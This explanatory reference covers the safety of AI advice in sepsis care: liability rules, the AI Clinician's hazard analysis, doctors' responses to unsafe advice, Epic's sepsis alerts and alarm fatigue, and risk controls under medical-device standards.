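In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

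Disclosing the AI's error rate has the best evidence, since mock jurors were more lenient once they knew it. It would also help doctors decide which flags to doubt. The insurance requirement matters because, without it, protecting doctors from liability could leave patients with a claim against a company that can't pay.

The shield might not reduce needless testing. In Bernstein's scenarios, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so no AI product had harmed the patient. A law that protected doctors only when they followed bad advice would not protect a radiologist who overruled a flag. It would make agreeing with the AI even safer by comparison, giving doctors another reason to follow advice they doubted.

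A better law would protect careful judgment whether the operator agreed or disagreed with the system. It could cover a doctor who examined the scan before seeing the AI's output, recorded a reason for following or rejecting it, and turned out to be wrong. The second mock-jury experiment suggests that jurors are already more lenient toward careful doctors, although more than half still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice.

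## A hazard analysis of sepsis treatment advice with the clinician included

Doctors can guard only against errors they notice in time. Researchers at Imperial College London studied the AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. They counted how often it gave unsafe advice and tested whether intensive-care doctors would stop such advice.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood. Too much fluid can also make organs fail, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors disagree about the best balance between fluids and vasopressors. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with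 septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe building the system with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the greatest long-run reward. They took the records of 17,083 stays in the intensive-care units of an American teaching hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. The data for each step included 48 measurements of the patient and the doses of fluid and vasopressor the doctors had given, each grouped into five levels, giving 25 possible combinations. The program earned points for patients who were alive 90 days later and lost points for those who had died. It then worked out which combination was expected to earn the most points for each type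 of patient.

The system's creators never tested its doses on patients, so they had to evaluate it from old records too. In 79,073 further stays at 128 hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have recommended. That is weak evidence that following its advice would save lives, because patients with unusual problems may receive unusual doses and die more often. The system would have recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17%.

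Komorowski and colleagues expected physicians to keep exercising their own judgment. The evidence has advanced little since then. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most studies of AI advice on fluids still rely on past patient records.

### Four hazards and a retrained model

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician with a safety-engineering method that links the hazards of a whole system to requirements for its learned component. With expert clinicians, they defined four hazards that cover too much and too little of each treatment. The table shows how often human clinicians made each unsafe decision when the patient's condition made it possible. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury.

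| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| B. Maximum vasopressor, with mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C. No fluid, with low blood pressure and a low reading in the central veins, a sign of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D. Maximum fluid for a patient with normal blood pressure who has already retained more than 10 litres | 9,409 | 37% |

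The researchers then retrained the model, taking away 30 points for every decision that met one of these definitions. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. (The rows of the table imply 1,000 more for the clinicians, perhaps because some decisions met two definitions.) The retrained model therefore made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians, but only 6% fewer than the original model.

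Even that improvement may be overstated, because the researchers counted unsafe recommendations on the same data they had used for training, and looked only for the hazards they had just penalised. They did not count other dangers, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure. The comparison with clinicians is also uncertain, because some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors may keep blood pressure unusually high after certain brain haemorrhages, and may leave it low in a dying patient.

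The clinicians' treatment rates roughly indicate which bad recommendations they would notice. They almost never gave the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure, so advice to do so should look strange to them. But they left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time when hazard A was possible. A doctor already inclined to wait would see nothing odd in advice to wait, so the doctor and the model would miss the same cases, as the mammogram readers and their software did.

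### Do intensive-care doctors stop unsafe advice?

The safety case counted recommendations and left the clinicians' response to later work. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied that response in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six patients. The doctors first chose their own doses, then saw advice supposedly from an AI system and could revise their doses. The researchers made the advice unsafe for two of the six patients. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

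| Response | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The 92% figure for stopping unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who would not have stopped it themselves but asked a senior doctor for a second opinion. Counting them assumes the senior doctor would have been available and would have rejected the advice.

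The 83% is probably higher than a hospital could expect. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had designed them to look wrong to most clinicians. The doctors were under no time pressure, had committed to a dose beforehand, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. They also had to answer a direct question about stopping the advice, which nobody asks on a ward. The experiment provides good evidence about hazard B but little about hazard A, where the unsafe choice is common.

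Advice could influence doctors even when they rejected it. On average, doctors shifted their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, mainly because the unsafe doses were much further from the doctors' own. As a fraction of that distance, the shift did not differ significantly between the two. However, the doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

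Stopping 29% of safe advice can also harm patients if the advice is better than the doctor's own plan. Suppose that 2% of recommendations are unsafe, roughly the retrained model's rate, and that doctors behave as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. A hospital might take these 301 rejections as proof of careful checking, although 94% of the rejected advice would be safe.

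The explanations on the screen seem to have done little to help the doctors catch errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra looks went to the recommended dose and hardly any to the four explanations beside it, though the group was too small to rule out a modest difference. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They had probably compared the recommended dose with the one they already had in mind, which catches an error only if the doctor's own dose is reasonable and the AI's is clearly different.

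*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer. Seeing the AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by 90 millilitres an hour compared with those of doctors who saw none. The shift was about the same, at 85 millilitres an hour, when the suggestion came with a list of the factors that had most influenced the AI. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow them, so a manufacturer can't find out whether an explanation works by asking users if they find it useful.

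### The Epic sepsis alert

Doctors received the AI Clinician's simulated advice once per patient and were waiting for it, whereas sepsis alerts interrupt people who are doing something else. The best-known sepsis alert comes from Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals. Epic's model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

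Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 181 stays, including 22 of those with sepsis, and missed the other 44 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%, and staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. A patient without an alert still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients, so the lack of an alert was weak evidence against sepsis.

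Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on this definition can score well by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating, but those alerts come too late to help, even if they are correct.

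The number of alerts a model sends can also change quickly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. A Michigan hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) and found it better than the first version in every comparison. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. But staff would still face 21 to 35 alerts for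 each case that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### How false alarms hide true ones

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to alarms after many false ones. Even careful staff can develop it. Suppose a nurse gets 25 alerts in a shift, one of them true, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take more than two hours. If the nurse has half an hour, they can check six, and six chosen at random would include the true one only 24% of the time.

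Nurses would choose to check the patients who looked ill. This is sensible, but it removes much of the alert's value, because a nurse might have noticed those patients anyway. True alerts are most useful when the patient still looks well, but that is also when they are easiest to dismiss.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated this for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, using a standard configuration that Epic had not adapted to their hospitals. Counting each hospital stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience, they found 24. Muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC from 0.62 to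 0.53, hardly better than guessing, probably because an early false alert muted a later true one for the same patient. Clinicians cannot act on a true alert that has been muted.

These studies counted alerts but did not measure how staff responded to them. There is one encouraging sign from a different alert, TREWS. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. The patients whose alerts went unaddressed may have differed in other ways, such as being on busier wards.

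### Guidewords for outputs that people act on

Counts of unsafe doses and false alerts do not cover every way advice can go wrong. Engineers in the chemical industry faced a similar problem and developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1970s. A team of experts divides a plant into parts and combines each part's properties with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late". For example, the team combines "no" with "flow" and asks what could stop the flow in a pipe, what would happen next, and how to prevent it.

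*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to machine learning. It separately analyses the whole system, the model's development and the model's internal layers, and adds the guidewords "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" covers data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable" covers data that nobody can label. The example is an underwater robot that steers itself into a dock. The people in the analysis are mainly developers who mislabel data or choose bad settings, since no operator has to decide whether to believe the robot's output.

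A hazard analysis of advice to clinicians also needs guidewords that describe how the output looks to them. The following list is this reference's own, based on the cases in earlier sections, and is not part of any standard.

- *Wrong but plausible*: the output is wrong but resembles what the operator might have chosen.
- *Wrong and conspicuous*: the output is so odd that most operators would question it.
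- *Absent and read as all-clear*: the system gives no output, and the operator takes this to mean that nothing is wrong.
- *Late*: the output would have been right earlier, or arrives after the operator has acted.
- *Too many*: unimportant outputs use up the attention that an important one needs.
- *Overconfident*: a wrong output comes with a high confidence score.
- *Underconfident*: a right output comes with a low confidence score.
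- *Right but disbelieved*: the operator rejects a right output for some other reason, such as past false alarms or an unfamiliar recommendation.

Some outputs fit more than one guideword. For example, a plausible but wrong dose shown with 95% confidence is also overconfident. When estimating risk, the analyst should count such an output only once, under the guideword that best explains why the operator would make a mistake.

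### A dosing adviser, ranked with and without the clinician

The next table applies the list to an imaginary adviser that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses every hour for a doctor to approve. The actions and times are judgments, not measurements. The ranks, where 1 is the most serious, come from the mostly invented numbers in the table after it.

| Guideword | Output error | What the clinician sees | Likely action | Time to correct | Who is expected to catch it | Rank before → after counting the clinician |
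|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible | Advises waiting when blood pressure is very low | A common choice | Approves | An hour or more | Doctor | 2 → 1 |
| Wrong and conspicuous | Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | A startling dose | Rejects | Minutes | Doctor or pump limit | 1 → 8 |
| Absent and read as all-clear | No advice because a blood result is missing | An unchanged screen | Leaves the dose alone | Several hours | Nobody in particular | 3 → 4 |
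| Late | Advises more fluid after the doctor has already given some | A reasonable dose | Gives fluid twice | An hour | Doctor or nurse | 4 → 6 |
| Too many | None in the dose, but constant prompts for tiny changes | Another prompt | Dismisses an important one | Until the next check | Nurse | None → 3 |
| Overconfident | Moderately wrong dose with 95% confidence | A dose that seems certain | Approves without rechecking | An hour or more | Doctor | 5 → 5 |
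| Underconfident | Right dose with 55% confidence | A doubtful dose | Keeps a worse dose | An hour | Senior doctor | None → 7 |
| Right but disbelieved | None, but the dose is unusual | An unfamiliar plan | Keeps a worse dose | An hour or more | Nobody, since a doctor has already checked | None → 2 |

The "before" score is the number of cases multiplied by a severity from 1 to 10, assuming that every recommendation goes straight to the pump. The "after" score also includes the two human factors from the harm formula. The 17% and 29% come from the simulation with 38 doctors, and all the other inputs are invented.

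| Guideword | Cases per 10,000 recommendations | Severity | Clinician takes the wrong action | Harm comes before correction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible | 60 | 5 | 60% | 50% | 300 | 90 |
| Wrong and conspicuous | 40 | 10 | 17% | 20% | 400 | 14 |
| Absent and read as all-clear | 50 | 4 | 70% | 40% | 200 | 56 |
| Late | 60 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 180 | 36 |
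| Too many | 100 | 5 | 40% | 30% | 0 | 60 |
| Overconfident | 20 | 5 | 80% | 50% | 100 | 40 |
| Underconfident | 60 | 4 | 50% | 20% | 0 | 24 |
| Right but disbelieved | 200 | 4 | 29% | 30% | 0 | 70 |

Three rows score zero before the clinician is counted because the pump would have delivered an acceptable dose. The cases in those rows are good recommendations that would have improved on the clinician's own plan. In the "too many" row, they are the important prompts that arrive among trivial ones.

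Conspicuous errors fall from first place to last, and plausible errors now rank highest. The order in the middle means little, since small changes to the invented numbers would alter it. The last-place ranking of conspicuous errors is less sensitive to those numbers. Even if doctors approved 29% of these errors instead of 17%, their score would rise only to about 23, which is still the lowest. It would rise much further if nobody could reverse the dose in time, because the severity is so high.

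Whether "right but disbelieved" should rank second depends on the purpose of the analysis. A patient whose doctor rejects good advice is usually no worse off than if the hospital had never bought the adviser, so a manufacturer that counts only the harm its product adds could reasonably leave that row out. A hospital that has cut staff because it expects the adviser to improve treatment would need to include it.

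The clinician can also have information that the model lacks. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that cannot be recorded electronically, which may lead the AI to recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged. In the table's terms, this error is conspicuous to a clinician at the bedside but plausible to a doctor who approves doses from an office.

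### Testing the claim that the clinician will check

Manufacturers of advisory software often list the clinician's review as a risk control, meaning a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Retraining the AI Clinician removed 6% of its unsafe recommendations, while doctors who stopped 83% of such recommendations would catch most of the rest. The safety of the whole system would therefore depend mainly on the doctors' review, which the safety case didn't measure.

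ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks risk controls by priority. A manufacturer should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures such as automatic limits, and only then turn to safety information and training. The manufacturer must verify that each control is effective and consider whether it creates new risks.

Under this standard, a line in the manual telling doctors to review every dose is safety information, the lowest priority. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions just as often when they saw an on-screen prompt to verify them. A screen that makes doctors enter their own dose before seeing the advice is more plausibly a design measure, because it changes what they do. A pump that blocks extreme doses is a protective measure, and works even if the doctor doesn't notice the error.

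IEC 62366-1, the related standard on usability, requires manufacturers to identify the situations in which a user's action or inaction could lead to harm, and to test the finished interface with representative users. It counts mistakes as part of normal use rather than misuse, so the manufacturer should have planned for a tired doctor who mistakenly approves a plausible dose at 4 a.m.

To test the doctors' review, the manufacturer would have to plant examples of each guideword, give the doctors a realistic workload, and avoid asking them whether they would stop the advice. It should report a separate result for each guideword, because a single figure of 83% would not show whether the doctors caught nearly all the startling doses but few of the ordinary-looking ones.

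To show with 95% confidence that doctors miss fewer than 1% of plausible errors, a manufacturer would need to plant about 300 errors and have doctors catch every one. If each doctor saw only two, to avoid arousing suspicion, the test would need 150 doctors, about four times as many as took part in the simulation. Few manufacturers will manage this, so few will have the evidence to claim that human review is almost perfect.

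A second person is no more reliable. In the simulation, the "nurse" tried to persuade each doctor to accept one piece of unsafe advice, and two junior doctors gave in. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, and senior doctors in 28%. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior doctors only if they can reach a senior colleague. A manufacturer that relies on senior colleagues being available should find out how long they take to respond at night.

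The adviser could even remove a check that already works. Festor and colleagues note that intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the drugs to reach it, rather than prescribing exact hourly doses. The nurse would soon notice if the pressure was too high or too low, whatever the reason. If the adviser prescribes a fixed dose for the next hour, a wrong dose may run until the next recommendation. An adviser that recommended a target would leave the nurse's check in place, at least for errors in the dose.

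The four hazard definitions could serve as another safeguard. They are simple limits on doses and measurements, so a separate program could check every recommendation against them. If the measurements were correct, it would catch all 18,929 unsafe recommendations that remained after retraining, including those that doctors would find plausible. It would also block some unusual doses that a patient needed, so doctors would need a way to override it. If it left the screen blank when it blocked a dose, doctors would have a missing recommendation in place of a wrong one, so the screen should give the reason, for example that the patient's blood pressure is below 55 and the adviser has recommended no treatment.
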